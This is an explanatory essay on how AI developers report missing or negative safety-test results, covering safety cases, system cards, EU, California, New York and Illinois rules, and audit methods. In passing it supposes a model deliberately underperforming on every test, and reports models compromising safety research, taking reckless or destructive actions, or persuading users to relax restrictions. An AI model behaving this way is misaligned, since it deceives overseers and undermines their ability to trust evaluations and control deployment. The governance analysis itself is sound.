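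The reviewers praise DeepMind for being unusually open in listing several defeaters itself. But DeepMind said the case would hold for the near future, and it neither estimated the risk from those defeaters nor explained why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers conclude that nobody can accept the remaining risks while defeaters are unmitigated. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is less strict. It says that an open defeater shows where a case needs more work but doesn't mean the case will fail.

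Both positions make sense at different times. While a developer is still building its case, open defeaters are a to-do list. When it decides to release the model, somebody has to resolve each one or explain in writing why the company accepts the risk. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to make a release decision or had published it as research. They applied the stricter standard for release decisions, which may be unfair to a research paper but is right for a risk report.

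### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the accident for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards like this one. The review's executive summary, which appears online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards had both labels, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct, so the share with at least one label was less than 70%.

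The engineers' own records therefore showed that nobody had properly assessed the hazard. That information was then lost in stages:

1. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, the impression that it had finished the work. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. For many of them, its reports offered only a vague recommendation of further work.
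2. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully and signed the work off. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them.
3. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. He found that most people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him describing a "yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

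Diagrams don't prevent this kind of failure. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that he had seen GSN drawings yards long, and that a diagram whose top goal is "the system is safe" can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, about diagrams containing the claim that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated", with a reference to a separate hazard log. If hazards are still open in the log, readers won't see them in the diagram.

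Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues say that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have helped less than a rule that nobody could sign off a case before seeing the number of open hazards. AI developers should have such a rule too, since assuming that a model is safe because the last one caused no disaster is as tempting as assuming that a system is "safe anyway", and rests on far less experience.

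### How much one untested risk matters

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is free of five serious risks. It has tested four of them and is 98% confident that each is absent. It hasn't tested the fifth, but before any test it would put the chance that this risk is absent at 80%. If the five are independent, its confidence in the whole claim is

0.98⁴ × 0.80 = 0.74

If the developer leaves out the fifth risk, the calculation becomes 0.98⁴, or 92%, even though the model hasn't changed and the developer has learned nothing new about it. The 92% is correct for the four remaining risks, but misleading if the summary presents it as the confidence that the model is safe.

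The next table uses the same prior and the tests from the earlier Bayes' rule example, which never raise a false alarm.

| What the developer does about the fifth risk | Confidence that the fifth risk is absent | Confidence that all five are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test it | 80% | 74% |
| Gets a clean result from a test that catches 60% of dangerous models | 91% | 84% |
| Gets a clean result from a test that catches 95% of dangerous models | 98.8% | 91% |

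Leaving out the risk therefore produces a slightly higher figure than testing it well and getting a clean result. A developer that wants an impressive figure has no reason to run the test unless it has to count the untested risk.

The risks may not be independent. A very capable model, for example, may be more dangerous in several ways at once. Even so, the chance that at least one risk is present can't be more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 4 × 2% + 20% = 28%. Confidence that all five risks are absent is therefore at least 72%, and at most 80%, the confidence in the least certain part. By the same reasoning, confidence that the four tested risks are absent is between 92% and 98%. The two ranges don't overlap, so no assumption about how the risks are related can justify using the higher figure for all five.

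These limits assume the 80% is the developer's view after seeing the other four results. If good results on those four make the fifth risk less likely, the developer can raise the 80% but has to explain why.

A weakness that all the tests share does more harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model deliberately underperformed in every test. If it did, the four clean results are worthless, and confidence that each of those risks is absent goes back to, say, 80%. Allowing for this possibility lowers confidence that all four are absent from 92% to 87%, and confidence in the five-part claim from 74% to 70%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a defeater of this type, in which two of the claims rest on the same method of testing.

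Real safety cases have many more parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a small piece of a cyber safety case, with seven components, and found that 95% confidence in the whole piece required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that developers can be that confident when judging uncertain future events. The requirement would be lower if several different arguments supported the same claim, because the others could still support it if one failed. They also found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, so a developer shouldn't report "74%" in its summary as if it had measured it. The calculation is more useful for deciding which test to run next. Raising confidence on each of the four tested risks from 98% to 99.9% would bring the total only to just under 80%, less than even the weaker test of the fifth risk would achieve.

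### Good data and a missing argument

A report can include every test result and still give no reason for its conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI said several biology tests showed its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its "High" threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for the model o3. OpenAI said o3 scored so well on one that the test was close to saturation. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the threshold but didn't explain how these scores supported that conclusion, or what scores would have led to a different one.

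One critic argued more generally that the results OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published that year mostly didn't support their claims that their models were safe. The critic said that scores at or above expert level look more like evidence of danger, and that it was up to OpenAI to explain why they weren't.

OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right. A model can answer written questions better than an expert without enabling a novice to do the laboratory work, and the later trial with 153 novices gives that idea some support. But in safety-case terms, OpenAI supplied the claim and the evidence without the argument connecting them. If this was OpenAI's reason, the report should have included it, so that readers could notice that it needed evidence from a laboratory as well as from written tests.

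Labels and scorecards can hide how a company reached its conclusion. *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports* (Samadi, 2026) examines OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o, which rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The evidence for the "medium" rating was mixed. The model's written arguments only just crossed the threshold, and its voice didn't meaningfully add to the risk. Overall, its text was no more persuasive than professional writers' work, although it did better in three of twelve cases. Samadi suggests that readers ask what public claim a table supports and where that claim would go too far.

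### Checking a summary against its report

Simula made a different complaint about the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its researchers found several regressions, areas where the new model did worse than earlier ones. They accept that Anthropic disclosed these, but say it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Readers can check that claim against the card's four-page opening, which includes the change log and executive summary.

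| Where Simula found a decline | What Anthropic wrote in the executive summary |
|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | There were "some regressions", which changes to the Claude app's standing instructions had largely dealt with |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | The model was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, scored between them on coding and computer-use tests, and got the best result so far on one outside test |
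| Compromising safety research, which AISI found to be about seven times as likely as with older versions | No mention |

Simula's criticism on self-harm seems too harsh, because Anthropic did use the word "regressions" in the summary, although the paragraph begins by saying that the models perform similarly to previous ones. The entry on hidden instructions is accurate, but readers would have to work out that a score between those of two earlier models is also a decline from the better one.

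The criticism is fair for safety research. AISI's alignment tests have their own section, starting on page 129. In the executive summary, Anthropic rated alignment risk as low and described the model's conduct as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. It also admitted that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. But the summary should have included the sevenfold rise in a behaviour that could make other safety work less reliable.

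"Seven times" is itself a poor summary, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%. A developer should give both rates and, if it believes the increase doesn't change its overall judgement, explain why. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide.

### Rules for summaries

OpenAI's GPT-4o scorecard sensibly set the model's overall rating to match its highest-risk category. The model was rated "medium" overall because of persuasion alone. But this rule fails if blank categories are ignored. If OpenAI had not tested persuasion and had left that row empty, the same model would have been rated "low" overall.

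If any risk in the developer's own framework is marked *not assessed* or inconclusive, the overall rating should not be "low". Such an entry should not stop the developer from reporting a danger it did find. Cancer staging works the same way. A patient whose regional lymph nodes could not be assessed (NX) generally cannot be given an overall stage, unless the cancer is already known to have spread to distant parts of the body.

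The table applies this to a framework with four risks.

| Status of the four risks | What the summary may state |
|---|---|
| All four below threshold | "Below threshold on all four risks in our framework" |
| Three below threshold, manipulation not assessed | "Below threshold on three of four risks. We did not assess manipulation, so we give no overall rating" |
| Cyberattacks at or above threshold, manipulation not assessed, two below | "At or above threshold for cyberattacks. We did not assess manipulation" |
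| Three below threshold, manipulation carried over | "Below threshold on three of four risks. Our conclusion on manipulation rests on tests of Wren 2" |
| Three below threshold, manipulation result withheld | "Below threshold on three of four risks. We are withholding the manipulation result", followed by the verdict of any outside body that has seen it |

These sentences are short enough to fit in a press release and should appear there as well as in the report. Someone from the testing team should check every shorter version against the status table before it goes out. A summary that mentions where a model improved should also mention where it got clearly worse.

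If the framework lists dozens of minor risks, developers will never finish testing them all, so "no overall rating" could appear on every report and readers could stop noticing it. The rule should therefore apply only to risks serious enough that a bad result would change the decision to release the model. Developers can also close some gaps without running the missing test.

The first is to test an ability that the harm requires. If every way for Wren 3 to sabotage Northmoor's work requires it to write working code, and a strong test shows that it can't, Northmoor can mark sabotage *assessed, below threshold* and state its reasoning. The argument fails if Wren 3 could sabotage the work without writing code. DeepMind made the same kind of argument about stealth in its safety case, and one good counterexample from the reviewers was enough to put it in doubt.

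The second is to show that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model has the dangerous ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* says that many of the defeaters it lists would be fatal to a case that relied on inability alone, but matter less because the case also relies on controls. In the five-risk example, suppose the untested risk is manipulation, and the developer lets only a small group of trained staff use the model. If there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerously persuasive and a 10% chance that the restriction fails, the chance of both is 2%. Confidence that this release is safe on all five risks rises from 74% to 90%.

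That conclusion is about the release, not the model. The model's row should still be marked *not assessed*, with a second row for "manipulation, with restricted access". The conclusion stops applying as soon as the developer gives more people access. The calculation also assumes that the restriction is just as likely to hold against a dangerous model as a harmless one. A very persuasive model might talk its users into relaxing the rules. If that raised the restriction's chance of failure from 10% to 50%, overall confidence would be 83%.

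## What reporting rules require and what audits of published reports found

Good practice on summaries is voluntary, but the EU, California, New York and Illinois also have rules on what AI developers must report. None of them has a general requirement that a developer state when it did not test for a risk, although the EU's rules come close in two places.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies either way, so companies that don't sign have to show that they comply by other means. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,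 whichever is higher.

The safety chapter (Samwald et al.) names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks, and must test the model for each one with state-of-the-art methods. Northmoor's four risks fit this list fairly well, with sabotage falling mostly under loss of control. If Northmoor had signed the Code and nobody had tested Wren 3 for manipulation, the company would probably have broken the Code.

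The Code therefore forbids most test omissions instead of requiring developers to disclose them. This is the stronger approach if someone checks compliance. But a developer that skips a test anyway does not have to say so in the required report.

#### What the regulator receives

Around the time of release, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, along with how staff ran and scored each test and what elicitation they used. Northmoor would be in breach if a manager left out a bad manipulation score, or had staff test several versions of a model and then reported only the mildest result. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have already tested several versions of a model to look good on general benchmarks, and that they could do the same with safety tests.

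The developer first judges which results are relevant. The AI Office can check that judgement by asking for a detailed description of the tests conducted under the Code, which the developer must keep for at least ten years.

The Model Report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops staff from picking the most flattering examples, but if a model does something dangerous in 5% of runs, five samples have only a 23% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any test that the release decision depends on.

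Measure 7.4 comes closest to requiring developers to report a missing test. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators. A developer that used none must justify this to the AI Office in its Model Report, and the Code accepts only two reasons. One is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The other is that the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer must also allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

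This measure covers only who did the testing. The requirement to use outside evaluators applies to each risk separately, but a developer must justify not using them if "no independent external evaluator was involved". A developer that hired outside evaluators for biology but none for manipulation could therefore argue that it doesn't have to explain the omission.

The Code's plainest rule on missing information is in Measure 9.2, which covers serious incidents. A developer whose model was involved in one must send the authorities a list of facts, such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events, and must note in the report any that it doesn't yet have. It must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A hospital would code such a missing fact as `temp-unknown`, meaning that the answer is expected later. The Code also specifies that reporting an incident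 is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for developers to be candid. Neither the duty to note missing facts nor the protection against admitting wrongdoing applies to missing tests in a Model Report.

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The interim version must contain the reasons for going ahead with the launch but can omit the test results, so the AI Office may have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence for about three weeks afterward.

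#### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 calls for a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must still include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the Code doesn't require developers to mark where they removed something. If the summary omits a manipulation result, the bank that wants to use Wren 3 can't tell whether anyone ran the test, even though the AI Office may have read the result in full.

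CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. That seems right, but the chapter mainly covers what developers must give the regulator. Members of the public who rely on the Code have to trust that the AI Office reads what it receives.

### California, New York and Illinois

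California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its risk-related duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk they conducted under the framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

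A smaller developer with an equally powerful model has to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It can leave out risk assessments.

Large developers have to summarise the assessments they conducted, not list the ones they didn't. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and the law prescribes no particular tests. Two other clauses may still catch an untested risk:

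- A large developer must comply with its own framework, so skipping a test that the framework promised is a violation.
- No developer covered by the law may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

Under the second clause, "Overall risk is low" might be misleading if Northmoor knew that nobody had tested for half the risks on its list. The first clause is easier to apply but gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to 20 named tests in its framework can break the law by skipping any one of them, but it has almost no way to break the law if the framework says only "we will assess sabotage as appropriate."

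Both clauses also depend on a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The list doesn't include manipulation of public opinion or cyberattacks that a human hacker directs with the model's help. Northmoor could therefore probably leave manipulation out of its California report even if Wren 3 had reached the threshold, while the EU Code would require the company to give the AI Office the score.

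California's law is stricter than the EU Code about marking what a company has removed. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the published version must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. The developer must also keep the full text for five years. This comes close to the label *assessed, result withheld*. But the law requires only summaries, so a company that leaves a result out of its summary may have no redaction to explain.

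California's regulators don't routinely learn much more than the public does about a publicly released model. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law doesn't require them to submit the unredacted transparency report. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

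New York copied most of California's rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk, required summaries and redaction rule. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" with the state, for which the act lists ownership and contact details but not tests. Lawmakers delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

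Illinois has gone further by giving an outside auditor access to material that large developers don't publish. The governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's penalties match New York's and that large developers will need an independent audit every year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor must get unredacted versions of the published documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit.

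Such an auditor could establish that Northmoor never ran a sabotage test it had promised in its framework, which outsiders can't establish from public documents. But because the audit concerns the company's duties under that framework, it may not reveal that the company ignored a risk not mentioned there.

| Rule | What officials or auditors see | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | Must a developer state that it did not test for a risk? |
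|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, published July 2025 | Full report with all relevant results; a reason if no outside evaluator took part | A summary where necessary, with removals unmarked | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | To the AI Office, only if outside testing is missing; to the public, no |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The public report, plus confidential summaries about internal use | Summaries of the assessments conducted, with redactions described | $1 million per violation | No |
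| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | From 2028, an independent auditor sees unredacted documents | The developer's safety practices | $1 million, then $3 million | No, but an auditor may notice that a promised test is missing |

The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. Even the smallest developer classed as "large" has revenue of $500 million a year, or more than $1 million a day. A lawsuit that exposed a misleading safety claim would probably cost such a company more in lost customers than in fines.

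### When a report arrives late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. That card was short and gave few details about dangerous-capability tests. Google published a fuller version at the end of April. For weeks, people were using the model without being able to tell whether Google had assessed a given risk and found the model safe or had not assessed that risk.

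Under the EU Code, a developer can now delay its report to the AI Office by roughly three weeks if it first sends its reasons for proceeding. California requires a large developer to publish its report by the day it deploys the model, but sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company could argue that this exception covers an "experimental" release. That argument looks weak when anybody can sign up and use the model for ordinary work, but the law's text doesn't settle the question.

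In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without any report. California law now prohibits large developers from releasing a new frontier model without one. xAI has since published a card for Grok 4.20. Readers can now usually find a report, but they still have to work out whether it covers every risk.

### Voluntary reporting standards

Laws require developers to summarise their assessments but give little guidance on how much detail to include. Several voluntary standards provide that guidance. The most relevant to dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

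| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would rule the danger in or out |
| Construction and scoring | How many questions the test has and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version tested and the safeguards that were on |
| Model performance | How uncertain the score is and how many times staff ran the test |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, and how their version differed |
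| Interpretation | What would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand |

Few tests have to meet all 28 STREAM criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply when people grade the answers and three others when a model does. If a report gives no human baseline, it should explain why one wouldn't be suitable or feasible and offer another comparison. STREAM therefore has a provision for one kind of missing evidence, much like the EU Code's provision for missing outside evaluators.

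The criteria apply only to the tests that a report contains, so a developer can raise its score by leaving out a badly described test. Suppose a report describes four biology tests, three of which meet 80% of the relevant criteria and one only 20%. The average is 65%. If the developer deletes the fourth test, the average rises to 80%, although readers now know less.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a company could follow it while reporting a useless test. The first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, though the researchers think it would be easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. For now, Northmoor could follow STREAM fully and still omit manipulation and sabotage.

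Other standards also apply to tests that have already been run. Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, record the circumstances of an evaluation, including the evaluators' computing budget, their access to data, and whether anyone reviewed their work. This helps readers judge how thorough the evaluators could be. EvalCards present evaluation results in a short common format. AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers automated benchmark tests, so it offers little guidance on whether a developer should also have run a trial with human participants.

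Evaluation Cards, a 2026 format distinct from the similarly named EvalCards, are more useful for finding gaps because they flag empty fields. An ordinary model card has no field to leave empty, so readers have to notice missing information themselves. But like the hollow diamond in a GSN diagram, the flag doesn't explain why a field is empty.

McCaslin and colleagues also cite a proposed checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues that includes registering the analysis in advance. If a developer registered its list of tests too, readers could check the report against that list. None of the other standards makes this possible.

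### What audits have found

STREAM compared three companies' reports from 2025 and found that none of them met seven of the criteria, a quarter of the standard. The criteria differ in importance, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the important information was missing. With only three reports, one careful company could also have changed the result. The finding is still useful to people who write these reports. If no company supplies an item, customers have no better report to compare with and may not realise that they could ask for it.

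A comparison of reports also leaves out companies that didn't publish one. Grok 4, for example, launched without a report, so nobody could have marked it against STREAM at the time. Auditors who want to find the largest gaps should therefore start from a list of models, as the AI Agent Index did with agents.

The AI Agent Index covers 30 AI agents, with 45 fields for each, and found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, or 15%. The share was much higher for the results of internal safety tests, which matter most here. Developers disclosed none for 25 of the 30 agents, or 83%. A reader given only the 15% figure would think that agents were fairly well documented. Just as a developer shouldn't average its risks, an audit should report how much is missing for each type of information separately.

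In *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the practices of eight developers with the EU Code's requirements for qualified testers and independent outside evaluators. The comparison gives each company a column and covers one model from each, such as GPT-5 for OpenAI and Llama 4 for Meta. A company that has published nothing still has a column, so the absence is visible.

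The comparison applies the same standard to every company, including Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, none of which appears on the European Commission's list of signatories. This is a fair way to compare practices, but a low mark for one of these four isn't evidence that it broke a promise. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only one model per company, and developers often test their flagship more thoroughly than a smaller model released a month later.

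The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, which cover matters such as training data and computing power as well as risk. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Some of that drop may come from the indicators and companies added between the two editions rather than from changes in companies' behaviour. Comparing the same companies on the indicators common to both years would measure the trend better.

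These audits used different methods, but all suggest that developers publish much less about safety testing than an outsider would need. None measured how much testing took place.

### Why "nothing found" does not mean "nothing done"

Take the 25 agents with no published internal safety results. The table shows three histories that would all have produced that count.

| Agents whose developers ran internal safety tests | Results published | Tested, but no results published | Never tested |
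|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

In the first history, the developers of 25 agents need to start testing, while in the last they need to publish existing work. A government that took the count as evidence of the first history might pay for new tests when a disclosure rule would have done more good. Newspapers could accurately report that researchers found no published results for 25 agents, but not that 25 agents are untested.

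A fall in a transparency score can be misread in the same way, and a high score isn't evidence of safety. A company that reports five dangerous results scores higher on transparency than one that withholds five reassuring results.

Auditors can also miss results published in an appendix, a blog post or a separate paper by an outside evaluator. A public audit alone therefore can't establish whether a company hid a result, neglected to run the test or published a result that the auditor missed. Public audits are still useful because they accurately measure whether results are available to customers and regulators, who can't use a result they can't find, even if the test took place. Learning what happened inside a company requires asking it or inspecting its records.

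### How to audit one report

The following procedure is for an outsider who has one risk report and no special access. It takes longest for the first model from a company, because the outsider can reuse much of the list for the next one.

1. **Save the report and note its date.** Developers revise their cards, so keep a copy of the version you used, along with its change log. Choose a closing date for the search.
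2. **List the risks before reading the results.** Start with the framework that was in force on the day of release. Add the four risks in the EU Code and any that the company covered for its previous model. Record why each risk is on the list.
3. **Find every test that the report mentions.** Read the methods, appendices and executive summary as well as the results. For each test, note the model version, the safeguards, the threshold and the score. A test with a method but no score goes on the list too.
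4. **Enter a status for each risk.** Use one of the seven labels only if the developer gives enough information to support it. Otherwise write "not stated".
5. **Check how well the report describes each test.** Use STREAM for chemical and biological benchmarks. For any reassuring result, look for an upper limit on the score and evidence that the test catches dangerous models.
6. **Have a second person repeat steps 3 and 4.** They shouldn't see the first person's entries until they have finished.
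7. **Write to the developer about each gap.** Ask whether anyone tested this model for the risk and, if so, which side of the threshold the result was on. Set a deadline, and record a refusal separately from a failure to reply.
8. **Compare the summary with the completed table.** Look for conclusions that cover more risks than the tests do.
9. **Publish the whole table.** Give a page number for every entry, the wording of the questions to the developer, and totals for each status.

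Step 6 also gives an estimate of how many tests both readers missed. Suppose the first reader finds 40 tests in a long system card, the second finds 45, and 36 are on both lists. The second reader caught 36 of the first reader's 40, or 90%. If the second reader's 45 are also 90% of all the tests, the card contains about 50. The two readers have found 49 between them, so they have probably missed one. They may have missed more, because two people are likely to overlook the same footnote.

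Here is how the table might look for Wren 3, assuming that Northmoor answers some of the questions.

| Risk | Why it is on the list | What the report contains | Entry before writing to Northmoor | Entry after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Framework, EU Code | A low score and a threshold, but no sign of whether the test catches dangerous models | "Below threshold" according to Northmoor; strength of the test not stated | *Assessed, below threshold*: Northmoor sends an upper limit on the score, and results showing that the test flags models trained to have the skill |
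| Cyberattacks | Framework, EU Code | A low score from a test with the filters on | *Assessed, inconclusive* | *Assessed, inconclusive*: Northmoor has no result with the filters off |
| Manipulation | Framework, EU Code | Nothing | Not stated | *Not assessed*: Northmoor replies that nobody assessed this before launch |
| Sabotage | Framework, EU Code | Nothing | Not stated | Not stated: Northmoor doesn't reply |

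The auditor has explained one of the two blanks. Northmoor didn't answer the question about sabotage, which is a reason to press the company but doesn't justify changing "not stated" to "not assessed".

Northmoor's answer about manipulation is more believable than a statement that it had nothing to report, because the answer makes the company look worse. It may also have legal consequences. If Northmoor has signed the EU Code, it has admitted to skipping a required assessment, and the Code's assurance that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing applies only to incident reports. Because of that risk, a company with good legal advice might have left this question unanswered too.

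## A reporting rule for missing and negative results

The auditor of Wren 3 needed a letter, a deadline and a second reader to fill one of the two blanks in the table. Northmoor's own staff could have filled both in a few minutes. No law or standard yet requires developers to fill in such blanks for every risk, so the rule proposed below would add that requirement.

1. Before testing a model, the developer fixes a list of risks serious enough to affect the release decision.
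2. The risk report contains a table with one row for each risk on the list. The developer fills in every field of every row, even if the entry is "none".
3. The summary claims nothing that the table doesn't support.
4. The developer reviews each row by the date given in it, publishes the new version and keeps the old one available.

Each row has eight fields, all adapted from practices already in use.

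| Field | What the developer enters | Where the practice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A named danger from the advance list | EU chemical suppliers must address the same ten health hazards for every product |
| Status | One of the seven labels | Hospitals use codes for missing information |
| Model version | The exact version tested, and whether its safeguards were on | The STREAM standard asks for both |
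| Reason | Why this label fits | Chemical suppliers must explain why a product is "not classified" for a hazard |
| Decided by | A job title, and any serious disagreement | HL7 accepts "nothing known" only as a clinician's own statement, and STREAM asks about disagreements |
| Evidence | Scores, thresholds and limits, or "none" | Pathologists state how many lymph nodes they examined |
| Effect on the conclusion | What the developer must do, or may not claim, because of this entry | Doctors generally can't give a cancer an overall stage if they couldn't assess the lymph nodes |
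| Revisit by | A date, and any event that would bring it forward | European drug companies review gaps in their safety knowledge at set points |

### What chemical suppliers already have to do

The closest existing model is the safety data sheet, which suppliers of hazardous chemicals give to their customers. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/878* (2020) bars blank subsections and requires every sheet to list ten health hazards, including cancer and harm to fertility. A supplier that states a product is not classified for one of these hazards must give one of four reasons, which correspond fairly closely to the AI labels.

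| Supplier's reason for "not classified" | Closest AI label |
|---|---|
| No data | *Not assessed* |
| Getting the data is technically impossible | *Not assessed*, with the obstacle as the reason |
| The data are inconclusive | *Assessed, inconclusive* |
| The data are conclusive but don't meet the criteria | *Assessed, below threshold* |

In the last case, the supplier must use the set phrase "based on available data, the classification criteria are not met" and provide supporting information. Suppliers may not write "harmless", "no health effects" or anything else that suggests a product is not hazardous, so a chemical company could not use a sentence like Northmoor's "Overall risk is low".

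The regulation also covers the limits of a measurement. If a liquid's boiling point is too high for the supplier's method to measure, the supplier must state the temperature up to which it saw no boiling. An AI developer does much the same when it gives an upper limit with a low score. A supplier that uses data from a similar substance must name that substance, and a developer that marks a risk *carried over* should likewise name the source of that data.

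These rules help only when suppliers follow them. Textination's *Compliance of safety data sheets* reports that inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 sheets and found that 35% broke the rules or were missing. *NanoSafe III*, a safety guide for laboratories, also warns that sheets for nanomaterials often borrow data from the same material in bulk, although very small particles can behave differently. It cites a study of 67 such sheets that rated 36% unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable.

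Customers can also misread a sheet that the supplier filled in correctly. *Understanding the principles of CLP regulations* (Vincent, 2025), a guide to the EU's rules on classifying chemicals, lists "no classification means no hazard" as a mistake to avoid, because a product may be unclassified for lack of data. But a widely used French method for ranking workplace risks makes this assumption. The method, described in *A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings* (Aachimi, Marc and colleagues, 2023), multiplies a hazard score by an exposure score. It gives a product with no classification the lowest of five hazard levels, "very low", whether the supplier found no hazard or never assessed it. An unassessed product therefore tends to fall to the bottom of the list of things to fix.

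A bank that copies Northmoor's labels into its own risk software could make the same mistake. The proposed table therefore has a field for how each entry affects the conclusion, so that "not assessed" always comes with an instruction.

### A worked example with seven risks

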